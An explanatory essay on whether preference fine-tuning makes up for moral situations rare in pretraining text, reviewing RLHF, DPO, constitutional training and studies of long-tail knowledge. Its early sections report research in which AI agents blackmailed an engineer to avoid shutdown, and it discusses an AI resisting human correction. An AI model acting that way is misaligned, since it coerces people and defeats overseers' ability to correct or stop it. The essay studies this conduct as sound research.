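# Whether preference fine-tuning makes up for moral situations that are rare in pretraining text

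## Pretraining, fine-tuning and rare moral situations

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets its behaviour from several stages of training. In the first and largest, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Its developer then trains it further, on much less data, to act as an assistant with acceptable values. Both kinds of training affect how the model handles moral questions, because the documents contain many judgments of people's behaviour and the later training favours some ways of treating people over others. It is less clear how the model handles moral situations that the documents rarely describe.

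Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools, without a person approving each step) access to its email. The agent reads that an engineer intends to shut it down that afternoon. The inbox also contains messages that would ruin the engineer's marriage if they got out, and the agent could threaten to forward them. People have written a lot about blackmail, but very little about what a decent office assistant does when it is a program about to be shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that in fictional dilemmas, models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown.

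Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, considered three explanations for that response in the Claude 4 models. The training meant to make the model behave well might have rewarded such conduct by accident. Training for other skills might have generalised badly. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that the model fell back on its *pretraining prior*, the way it would behave after pretraining alone. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. The vast majority of the relevant training data was ordinary chat without tool use. On their account, the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories tend to go.

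### The stages of training

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token a little better. To do this well, the model has to predict cruel and mistaken passages as well as kind and accurate ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should learn that the misconception exists, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. *Post-training*, which covers all the training after pretraining that turns the model into an assistant, selects among the things the model is able to say.

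Olmo 3 shows the relative scale of pretraining and post-training, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens of text chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, then up to 100 billion more to accustom the model to long documents. For the model with 32 billion parameters, these three stages took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine days, including running each of its stages several times to find good settings. Pretraining and post-training are not fully separate, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put some instructions and worked reasoning into the middle stage, before post-training.

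Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model still learns by predicting the next token, but on prompts paired with the answers a good assistant would give. In *preference fine-tuning*, which typically follows, the model learns from judgments that one response is better than another. These judgments may come from a person or from a model applying written principles. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which borrows the Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 pairs of responses for preference fine-tuning. Both sets include chat, mathematics and precise instruction-following.

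Not every developer keeps to this order. Among the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 goes through SFT, then preference fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before preference fine-tuning and ends with a separate alignment stage, and one version of Olmo 3 goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses that score well. These pipelines mostly use "verifiable rewards", which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as scores supplied by a fixed rule, such as a program that checks the answer to a sum. No such rule can check whether advice to a grieving person was considerate, so these pipelines have to teach values mainly through SFT examples and preference comparisons.

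### From comparisons to behaviour

The best-known form of preference fine-tuning is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Because contractors ranked whole responses, each pair shows which one they preferred but not whether honesty, kindness or tidy formatting decided it. Ouyang and colleagues settled some conflicts in advance by telling contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Contractors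 agreed about 73% of the time.

People can't rank every response the model will produce, so the next step is to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their rankings. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training adjusts it so that preferred responses tend to get higher numbers, and the gap between two numbers represents the odds that a contractor would prefer one response to the other. The finished reward model can score any response to any prompt, but its scores are extrapolations for kinds of prompts that no contractor ranked. Ouyang and colleagues tested extrapolation to new judges by splitting their contractors into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups in the training data. This result is reassuring about new judges,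 but the test didn't measure how well reward models handle new kinds of situations.

In the last step, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the language model close to the SFT model because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, it could otherwise drift towards responses that the reward model no longer scores accurately. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for this last step, which needed no human labels.

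*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does not use a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a change of variables lets a developer optimise the same objective as RLHF by training the language model directly. For each stored pair of responses, DPO makes the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less probable, giving most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. It measures these changes against a fixed copy of the starting model.

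The difference between RLHF and DPO may matter for rare situations. With RLHF, a developer can use the reward model to score responses to prompts that no person has labelled, so the language model also learns from the reward model's extrapolations. DPO trains only on the situations in its stored preference pairs, so any effect on other situations depends on how the language model itself generalises.

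### Training on a written constitution

In *constitution-based training*, a written statement of values guides the example responses, the judgments or the documents. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, using 16 short principles about harmlessness. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harm, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model often complied. They then instructed it to point out what was harmful in its answer, according to a principle drawn at random, and to rewrite the answer. They did this four times for each prompt. They then trained a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers, so this phase is a form of SFT.

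The second phase resembles RLHF. The newly trained model produced two answers to each prompt, and another model picked the better one in a multiple-choice question that quoted one of the principles. These choices were used to train a reward model, which then provided the reward for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues used human judgments for helpfulness (135,296 comparisons) and the model's judgments for harmlessness (182,831). Some of the prompts for the harmlessness comparisons came from crowdworkers trying to bait a model into harmful talk, and a model wrote more based on their examples. The principles were very general (one was to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say"), but the model was trained to apply them mostly in hostile chats.

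By 2026 the list of principles had become more like a long essay. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Claude is meant to have and the reasons for them, and favours judgment over rules except for a few absolute prohibitions. The document runs to about 20,000 words, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). Part of the argument for giving reasons is that training on a narrow rule might generalise badly. Askell and colleagues imagine a model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where this does the person no good. It might learn more broadly that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself ahead of the person's needs.

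Anthropic says that Claude uses its constitution to produce four kinds of training material: texts that help a model learn and understand the constitution, conversations to which it might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. The responses can serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In one pipeline that Kutasov and colleagues describe, Claude takes a section of the constitution, invents a user with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, drafts a reply, and then rewrites it while consulting that section. The rankings can be used for preference fine-tuning. The texts are used for *document training*, which is further training on synthetic texts that resemble pretraining documents, such as articles about Claude or stories in which an AI behaves admirably.

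These routes differ enough that evidence about one does not automatically apply to another. If stories about admirable AIs improve a model's conduct, that supports document training, but it doesn't show whether training on comparisons between pairs of answers would have had the same effect.

### Three kinds of rarity

A *rare moral situation* is one that calls for moral judgment and whose combination of morally relevant features seldom appears in the pretraining text. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, use immigration to show how questions of value differ from questions of fact. Whether to stop it calls for a normative judgment, whereas its current rate can be looked up. Only the combination of features needs to be rare. Inboxes, shutdowns and blackmail are each common enough in text, but a program that has to decide what to do about all three at once is rare.

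Situations can be rare for different reasons, and the reason affects what fine-tuning would have to supply. The inbox case has an *unfamiliar setting with familiar values*. Nearly everyone who writes about blackmail condemns it, so the model already has the value but needs to apply it to its own conduct in a setting where the text offers few precedents. The nearest precedents may even be harmful. Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, in which many AIs behave badly. If they are right, the problem is partly that the text contains too many bad examples, as well as too few good ones.

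A situation may instead involve *a value that people seldom discuss*. For example, a dealer in horseshoe crabs might ask for the cheapest way to ship them alive. The setting is ordinary, but people have written far more about the suffering of dogs and chimpanzees than about that of horseshoe crabs, so a model could answer without recognizing that the animals' welfare is at stake. Fine-tuning would have to teach concern for horseshoe crabs directly or extend the model's concern for better-known animals to them.

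There are also *unfamiliar conflicts between familiar values*. Askell and colleagues discuss one at length, in which an AI is confident that its actions benefit people, but the humans with legitimate authority over it tell it to stop. Doing good and accepting correction are both familiar values, but human writers have seldom had to weigh them for an agent whose values nobody can yet verify. Askell and colleagues want Claude not to undermine human oversight even in this situation, because its confidence might rest on flawed values or a mistake. A model could understand both considerations well and still weigh them badly. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that Claude's training data is in some ways unlikely to reflect the kind of entity each new model is, so more such conflicts seem likely.

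That last example also shows that situations rare in pretraining text need not be rare in fine-tuning. Few older texts contain the conflict over oversight, but Anthropic wrote pages about it and can generate as many training examples of it as it likes. The hard cases are situations that are rare in pretraining text and that no developer thought to add later. Some will always remain because, as Kutasov and colleagues admit, nobody can list and train on every scenario in which a model might misbehave.

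### Coverage and dispositions

*Coverage* is the range of situations in a body of training data. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to respond to a morally relevant feature wherever it occurs, not just in particular situations. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to refuse when chat users ask for help with blackmail, and the model later has access to an inbox containing an engineer's messages that it could forward as a threat. If it acquired a disposition against coercion, it will leave the messages alone, because forwarding them as a threat would be coercion. But if it learned only how to answer that sort of chat request, its fine-tuning does not determine what it will do with the messages.

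Uniform behaviour across many situations does not show that a model has a disposition in this sense. Bai and colleagues found that too much reinforcement learning could make a model add stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to hostile prompts. The model used the phrase whether or not the user needed comfort.

*Transfer* is a change in behaviour that extends to situations, domains or values the training did not include. Researchers who want to detect a disposition have to look for transfer. In an early example, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data, which was over 96% English. This is encouraging, but it shows transfer of instruction-following, not of a moral value. The underlying model, GPT-3,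 could already do these tasks with more careful prompting, so pretraining had supplied the ability and fine-tuning only had to make its use more reliable. Pretraining may supply much less of the ability needed in a rare moral situation.

A model with the right dispositions and a model with a large stock of learned responses can behave identically in the situations that fine-tuning sampled, and both will pass an evaluation made of similar situations. Their behaviour differs only in situations the training left out. (Whether a model that answers well there does so for the right reasons is a further question.) The dispute is therefore about whether fine-tuning creates dispositions that also apply in rare situations or shapes behaviour only in the situations it sampled. The answer could be a matter of degree, and it could differ between the three kinds of rarity and between demonstrations, comparisons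 and documents.

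## The case that rarity in pretraining predicts moral failure

One view is that models will handle rare moral situations badly for the same reason they get obscure facts wrong: their pretraining text contains too little about them. The evidence for obscure facts is strong. Extending the explanation to moral situations is harder to defend, though it seems more plausible for some kinds of moral knowledge than for others.

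### What happens with rare facts

The classic study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023), predates ChatGPT. The researchers used software to tag the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of training text, then counted the documents relevant to each question. For a question asking where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This method is rough. When they read one of the counted documents for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

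Even so, the count predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and over 55% when about 10,000 were. Counting documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, predicted it less well. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, these simpler counts did not correlate with accuracy. So a model can be trained on many documents about Dante and many about Florence without learning that Dante was born there.

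The questions about rare facts weren't difficult to understand, since people who could consult the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the rarest ones. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they deleted every document relevant to a sample of trivia questions, about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but only a little on questions that had few, because the first model already did badly on those. This suggests that training on relevant documents does make a model more accurate.

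Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from this trend and estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to reach competitive accuracy and more than a quintillion to match people. More text might not help either, because facts that were rare in one of the five training corpora they compared were mostly rare in the others.

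Models have improved enormously since then, but they still do worse on rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. They didn't have the models' training data, so they used the number of scholarly works on a topic as a proxy for how often it appears there. In 37 of the 38 models, quality was higher on topics with more works. For 16 models of known size, this formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality:

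quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. Where the curve is steepest, a model scores about 0.12 higher on a topic with ten times as many works. The curve is almost flat near the top and bottom. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size, showed almost no overall correlation between frequency and quality, probably because it did well on most topics. Yet it scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the model has.

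Models may have more trouble recalling rare facts than storing them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models Wikipedia passages that stopped just before a fact, to see whether they could supply it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could do so for 95–98% of the facts tested. The models then had to answer questions about the same facts without the passage. Gemini 3 Pro could recall 85% of the facts it had stored from the most-visited pages, but only 63% of those from the least-visited. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed the gap from 21 points to 12.5.

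Rarity doesn't affect every model or measure in the same way. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced more of the known facts about popular entities than about obscure ones, but a smaller share of what it produced about the popular ones was correct. Llama 4 Scout produced few facts about either. The measured effect of rarity therefore depends partly on whether a test penalises errors or omissions, and the same would be true of a moral test. A model that is cautious in unfamiliar situations might rarely give terrible advice but often fail to help.

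### From facts to morals

The argument that moral competence will follow the same pattern goes something like this:

1. Models recall a fact less reliably when fewer pretraining documents connect its parts, and this remains true after post-training.
2. Models also get most of their moral knowledge from pretraining text.
3. So a model's moral competence in a situation will depend on how many documents connect the morally relevant features of that situation.
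4. In rare moral situations, few documents do.
5. Fine-tuning doesn't fill the gap, because developers mostly sample common situations too.
6. So fine-tuned models will be less competent in rare moral situations than in common ones.

Some direct evidence supports the second premise. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares seven models before and after post-training. Before post-training, all seven already had separate internal representations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five "foundations" of one theory in moral psychology. Post-training only strengthened or weakened these representations.

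The fifth premise is plausible too. People who write fine-tuning prompts have read much the same things as everyone else, so they may overlook the same situations other writers do. Anthropic's blackmail case fits this, since the model's safety training was mostly ordinary chat. Defenders of fine-tuning reply that developers train values again, with many examples, but don't reteach obscure facts. If that's right, the pattern's persistence for facts in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 is little evidence that it persists for values.

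The *frequency slope* is how much performance rises as the number of relevant pretraining documents increases. For BLOOM on trivia, the slope was about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. If rarity in pretraining predicts moral failure, the slope for moral competence should be positive after pretraining and stay positive after fine-tuning.

To refute this prediction, fine-tuning would have to help more in rare situations than in common ones, until the gap between them closed. Suppose a pretrained model gives acceptable answers in 40% of rare situations and 60% of common ones, and fine-tuning raises these figures to 70% and 90%. The model has become much better on average, but the gap is still 20 points, which is consistent with the prediction. An easy test could also hide a gap, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to do better on common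 cases.

### Can a model work out the answer?

The third step, from facts to moral competence, is the weakest, because a model has to memorise a person's birthday but may be able to derive a moral verdict from other things it has learned.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, distinguishes facts from skills. A model has to use some of its parameters to store a fact it can't deduce, such as that a Chinese hacking contest called USTC Hackergame started in 2014. But better training can pack more skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, into the same number of parameters. Among 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, Li found no clear improvement over time in factual recall at a given size. On the most obscure questions, even the best models got only about 22–28% right. If moral competence is more like a skill than a store of facts, we can't learn much about it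 from these results.

Judging a moral situation often seems more like a skill than like recalling a fact. Dante's birthplace can't be inferred from separate facts about Dante and Florence. But a model that classifies blackmail as wrong, and the threat in the inbox case as blackmail, can conclude that the threat is wrong without any training documents about AI agents with access to an inbox. So the finding that familiarity with the parts of a fact isn't enough may not apply to moral situations.

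People who ask for moral advice also usually describe the situation, whereas the trivia questions came without background. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the models no longer did worse on rare questions. With a description of a moral problem, the model doesn't have to recall what happened, though the description doesn't contain the verdict.

If a model needed separate documents for every combination of features, the problem would extend well beyond exotic cases about AI. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, an early system for judging everyday situations, and the large collection of example situations used to train it. Only about 7% of these situations counted as simple. The others added circumstances or combined several elements, and there are far too many such combinations for people to have written about each.

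Still, a model that can work out a verdict in principle may not do so in practice. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) altered well-known ethics cases to see whether models noticed. In one classic case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. According to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where some of the researchers work, the parents in the altered version had already consented. Many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

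This is probably the best moral example for the pessimistic view. The altered case is easier than the original, and the models had all the information they needed, but they answered the more familiar question. Soffer and colleagues suggest that patterns in training data may contribute to such errors, but they didn't count any training documents, and they tested models from 2025 or earlier. The case also shows how rarity can do harm even when a model has all the relevant principles, since the model can respond to a common situation that looks similar instead of the rare one it was given.

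Combining familiar considerations should help a model most when the setting is unfamiliar but the values are familiar, as with the inbox. It should help less with unfamiliar conflicts and seldom-discussed values, where the model may lack one of the considerations or give it the wrong weight. Good advice can also depend on obscure facts. Advice on shipping live horseshoe crabs, for example, has to account for the temperatures they can tolerate. Because models are less accurate about facts that are rare in pretraining text, their moral advice will sometimes be worse in rare situations, even if their values are fine.

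### Local norms

Some moral knowledge is much more like the fact of Dante's birthplace. A model can't deduce from general principles how people in a particular country feel about divorce. It has to learn this from what people there, or in similar countries, say.

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tested whether scores from models trained mainly on English text matched survey answers from 55 countries on 19 topics, such as divorce, euthanasia and political violence. For each country and topic, they calculated the score by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to favourable endings to a sentence, such as "always justifiable", with those it assigned to unfavourable ones.

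GPT-3's moral scores correlated at 0.85 with ratings from English speakers, but only at 0.41 with ratings from individual countries. On a second survey, covering 40 countries, the correlation was 0.50. The comparison with English speakers is somewhat unfair because their ratings covered less contentious matters, such as whether to kill people. But even on the same topics, the models matched the ratings from rich Western countries better than those from other countries. For countries outside the rich West, GPT-3 rated wife-beating and political violence as more acceptable than the people surveyed did.

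Ramezani and Xu were careful not to conclude that the models had too little text about these countries. The text might contain plenty about a country's morals but be written mostly by outsiders. More documents of the same kind could then make the model more confident without making it more accurate.

They also trained GPT-2, a smaller model, on sentences reporting survey respondents' views. This is closest to document training, since the model learned to predict text and saw no comparisons between answers. The correlation with the first survey rose from 0.27 to 0.83 on combinations of country and topic that the training left out. When the training left out whole countries, the correlation on those countries rose from 0.23 to 0.76, and when it left out whole topics, the correlation on those topics rose from 0.29 to 0.51. So even local norms are partly predictable from other norms. New topics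 were harder than new countries, though, and they are closer to rare moral situations.

The training lowered the model's correlation with English speakers' ratings from 0.80 to about 0.71, and the model still did better on Western countries than on others. It also taught the model only what people believe, so the result doesn't show whether an assistant would use that knowledge well when advising someone.

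Other evidence on cultural norms is more mixed. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?*, worried that models might develop "random and thus potentially harmful beliefs" in languages with little training data. In their first results, however, a multilingual model's moral scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 with human ratings in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. But the model had been trained in a way that encouraged it to represent translations of the same sentence similarly, and the test wasn't designed to detect cultural differences. Sharing knowledge across languages should help with norms that nearly everyone accepts, but it could also lead a model to apply the norms of widely used languages to everyone else.

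*Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024) reports that models tended to rate most topics as acceptable in most countries, while the survey answers varied widely. The scores also depended on which moral words the test used, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact correlations.

### Nobody seems to have counted moral situations

A direct test would count the pretraining documents about different moral situations and check whether models do better in the situations with more documents. There doesn't seem to be a published study that does this. For now, the prediction that models handle moral situations better the more common they are in pretraining text rests on an analogy with facts and on suggestive cases like the transfusion and the survey results.

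The size of the training data is no longer the main obstacle to counting how often something appears in it. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) took a week on 16 large machines to index all 7.4 trillion tokens used in the three text-prediction stages of Olmo 3's training. They then counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. After post-training, the larger of two Olmo models still ranked these by popularity in an order that closely followed the counts (correlation of about 0.8). Mozafari and colleagues hope to extend the method to events, topics and claims.

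Moral situations would be much harder to count than names. A story about a manager threatening to expose an employee's affair could teach a model something about the inbox case, even if the story never mentions AI. The inbox case is extremely rare if a researcher counts only documents about AI agents that find compromising emails, but it isn't rare if they count every document that involves coercion. They would have to try both counts, because which one better predicts a model's behaviour depends on how well the model generalises, and that is what's in dispute.

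Researchers would also need to record the content of the documents. Most documents that mention Dante's birthplace agree about it, so more of them should help a model answer correctly. But if Anthropic is right that science fiction trained its models to predict bad behaviour from AIs, more stories of that kind would make the models behave worse. Frequency would still matter a great deal, but the slope of good behaviour against frequency would be negative.

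## The case that fine-tuning makes up for rarity

Even if someone counted the moral situations in pretraining text and found that pretrained models handle the rare ones worse, defenders of fine-tuning would expect it to remove most of the difference. Their reason is that developers keep training a model's values in one situation after another until they release it.

### Why values might differ from facts

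Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place, but developers and commentators have defended enough parts of it to allow a reconstruction:

1. An obscure fact appears in a handful of pretraining documents, and post-training almost never returns to it.
2. Values bear on a large share of fine-tuning examples.
3. A value such as honesty is one tendency that a model exercises in many situations, unlike facts, which it has to learn one at a time.
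4. So each fine-tuning example that favours honesty can make the model more honest everywhere, including in situations that few pretraining documents describe.
5. With enough such examples, the model will behave well in rare situations too, whatever the pretraining count.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since developers have little reason to write fine-tuning examples about the birthplaces of minor poets.

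The second premise is plausible if an example can train a value without being about ethics. When a coding assistant admits that its program still fails a test, a comparison that favours this answer over a false report of success rewards honesty. But Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that the vast majority of Claude's interactions are everyday tasks, such as coding and writing, where safety, ethics and helpfulness don't fundamentally conflict. If fine-tuning data looks similar, a model gets a lot of practice at being honest when honesty is easy, but much less at weighing honesty against other considerations. The premise therefore supports the case more strongly for familiar values in unfamiliar settings than for unfamiliar conflicts between values.

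Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a trait that it doesn't directly reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how the average level of a trait changes under selection. One simulation used a small table of possible actions in place of a language model, and the reward depended only on each action's quality. A trait that tended to accompany high quality still became more common, while one that tended to accompany low quality became rarer. So if honest answers tend to be more accurate, training for accuracy could make a model more honest. Training could likewise make a model more flattering if flattering answers tended to score well.

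Anthropic comes closest to holding the third premise. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles" to show good judgment in novel situations. An article in Lawfare describes Claude's constitution as a work of virtue ethics, the Aristotelian tradition of evaluating people's dispositions before their rules or calculations. Anthropic also believes that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is, which is partly why the company prefers judgment to narrow rules.

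If narrow training has broad effects, a developer doesn't need to anticipate every situation. But Anthropic presents the claim about broad effects as its current understanding, and the claim describes a tendency, so it could hold for some values and not others. Broad effects would also make training mistakes more harmful, since bad lessons would spread as readily as good ones.

### Judging and achieving

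Since about 2024, some optimists about AI alignment have argued that judging outcomes is easier to learn than achieving them. A common worry is that as models become more capable, their skills will carry over to new situations but their values won't. If judging is easier, values should carry over at least as well as skills.

Human experience suggests that judging an outcome takes less knowledge than bringing it about. A person can oppose releasing a plague without knowing how to engineer one, and small children know what they want long before they are good at getting it. Checking a mathematical proof is also generally easier than finding one. The design of reward models supports the same idea. Rafailov and colleagues describe how developers often build a reward model by adding a single linear layer to the supervised fine-tuned model, which turns its internal state into a score. If one extra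 layer is enough to tell better responses from worse ones, the language model must already represent most of what distinguishes them.

On this view, the model gets those representations almost for free. People write constantly about what they value and whom they blame, so a model has to learn a great deal about values to predict their text. Text teaches much less about how to get things done over a long period in a messy world. (This contrast was sharper in 2024, when AI agents struggled with most long tasks. By January 2026, according to *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by an alignment researcher at Anthropic, Claude was writing almost all of the research code there.)

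The optimists also point out that when a model can't tell whether an action is good, it can assume the action is bad and do something else. This would work well for the agent with the compromising emails, because leaving them alone harms nobody, but badly in a medical emergency, where hesitating can be the worst thing to do.

A more serious problem is that knowing what people value is different from acting on it. A model that reasons badly about physics will make worse predictions on many subjects, so pretraining tends to correct it. Pretraining doesn't tend to correct indifference to human welfare, because a model can predict what a kind person would write without being disposed to act kindly. Developers therefore have to train that disposition deliberately. Defenders of fine-tuning can accept this and reply that pretraining supplies the knowledge, so fine-tuning only has to connect it to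 the model's conduct, which should take far less data than teaching morality from scratch.

This version of the argument leaves less for fine-tuning to do, but it is in some tension with the conclusion that it doesn't matter how often a situation appears in pretraining text. If models learn values because people write about them so much, they should learn less about the values people seldom discuss. A model could come to understand betrayal thoroughly from novels and advice columns and still learn almost nothing about what people owe horseshoe crabs.

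### How much do pretrained models already know?

The best evidence that fine-tuning mostly has to bring out moral knowledge a model already has comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026). The paper tested whether four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and no post-training could sort moral claims into true and false without any human answers to learn from. One claim was that it's polite to quit a job with no notice.

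A pretrained model may answer such questions badly just because nobody has trained it to answer questions. To avoid this problem, Alizadeh and colleagues used an algorithm called internal coherence maximisation. It starts by labelling a few claims true or false at random. It then repeatedly tries labelling another claim, or changing an existing label, and keeps the change if it raises a score. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. The score is higher when the model can predict each label from all the others, and lower when labels contradict each other, for instance by ranking A above B and B above A. The algorithm ends with the set of answers that is most coherent according to the model's own predictions.

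For all four models, these answers agreed with people's at least 81% of the time on 2,024 everyday judgments from the collection behind Delphi. The smallest Llama model had scored barely above chance when asked directly. The algorithm also did better than the chat versions of the same models, which had been through ordinary post-training. Alizadeh and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train models on the algorithm's labels. The results were about as good as with human labels, and slightly better for three of the four models. So the human labels seem to have added little to what the models had already learned in pretraining.

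Results varied more on ETHICS, a set of short scenarios grouped by type of moral reasoning. For Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on common-sense morality but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that weighing outcomes is intrinsically harder. If so, fine-tuning might also help less with unfamiliar conflicts between values, where a model has to weigh considerations with little precedent. But in their sample question, the model has to choose which of two games of hide-and-seek with a little brother was more pleasant, the one that made him giggle or the one that tired him out for a nap. Low accuracy on questions like that may be due as much to a debatable answer key as to the model.

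Another test comes somewhat closer to measuring the effect of rarity. It combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, from women to Mozambicans, to check whether models affirmed the same rights for everyone. Pretrained models gave the wrong answer in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9%, and the algorithm in 4.1%. Some of the errors with the original wording may have been about facts, since a claim that people in North Korea *have* a right could be false even if they *should* have it. All the models did much better when the statements said "should have".

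Alizadeh and colleagues also applied their method to preference fine-tuning, using 4,000 of the algorithm's labels to start training a reward model. This model was 71–75% accurate on moral claims, close to the accuracy of a reward model based on human labels. They used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant trained without human labels won 71.7% of head-to-head comparisons with the other.

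These results make it much more believable that a modest amount of fine-tuning can improve moral behaviour across many familiar situations. They are weaker evidence about rare ones, because most of the test questions were about ordinary life and Alizadeh and colleagues didn't sort them by how often similar situations appear in text. Their method also seems to work only for concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model. Because it favours labels that can be predicted from the other labels, it might push an unusual case towards the usual verdict, as when models in the altered transfusion case overrode parents who had already consented.

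The study thus supports the view that fine-tuning brings out values the model already has more than the view that it teaches them from scratch. Bringing them out may be enough for the agent with the inbox. Where pretraining left little to bring out, as perhaps with horseshoe crabs, fine-tuning would have to teach something new to make up for the rarity.

### How reward outweighs the starting model

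The mathematics of RLHF shows how much fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour in a situation it handles badly. As Rafailov and colleagues set it out, the last step of RLHF tries to maximise

average over training prompts of [expected reward − β × drift]

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities for its responses have moved from those of a fixed *reference model*, usually the SFT model. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's and averages it over the model's own responses. The number β sets how heavily drift counts against reward.

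For any one prompt, there is an exact formula for the best possible result. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, because any gain in reward would be cancelled by the extra penalty. This means that reward minus β × log(new probability ÷ reference probability) has to be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

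Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives response y to prompt x, r(x, y) is the reward, π\* is the ideal fine-tuned model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fine-tuning should multiply the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as a way of updating beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the drift penalty, the best strategy would be to give only the highest-scoring response, however unlikely it was under the prior. The penalty ensures that the prior always has some influence, though strong enough evidence can still overwhelm it.

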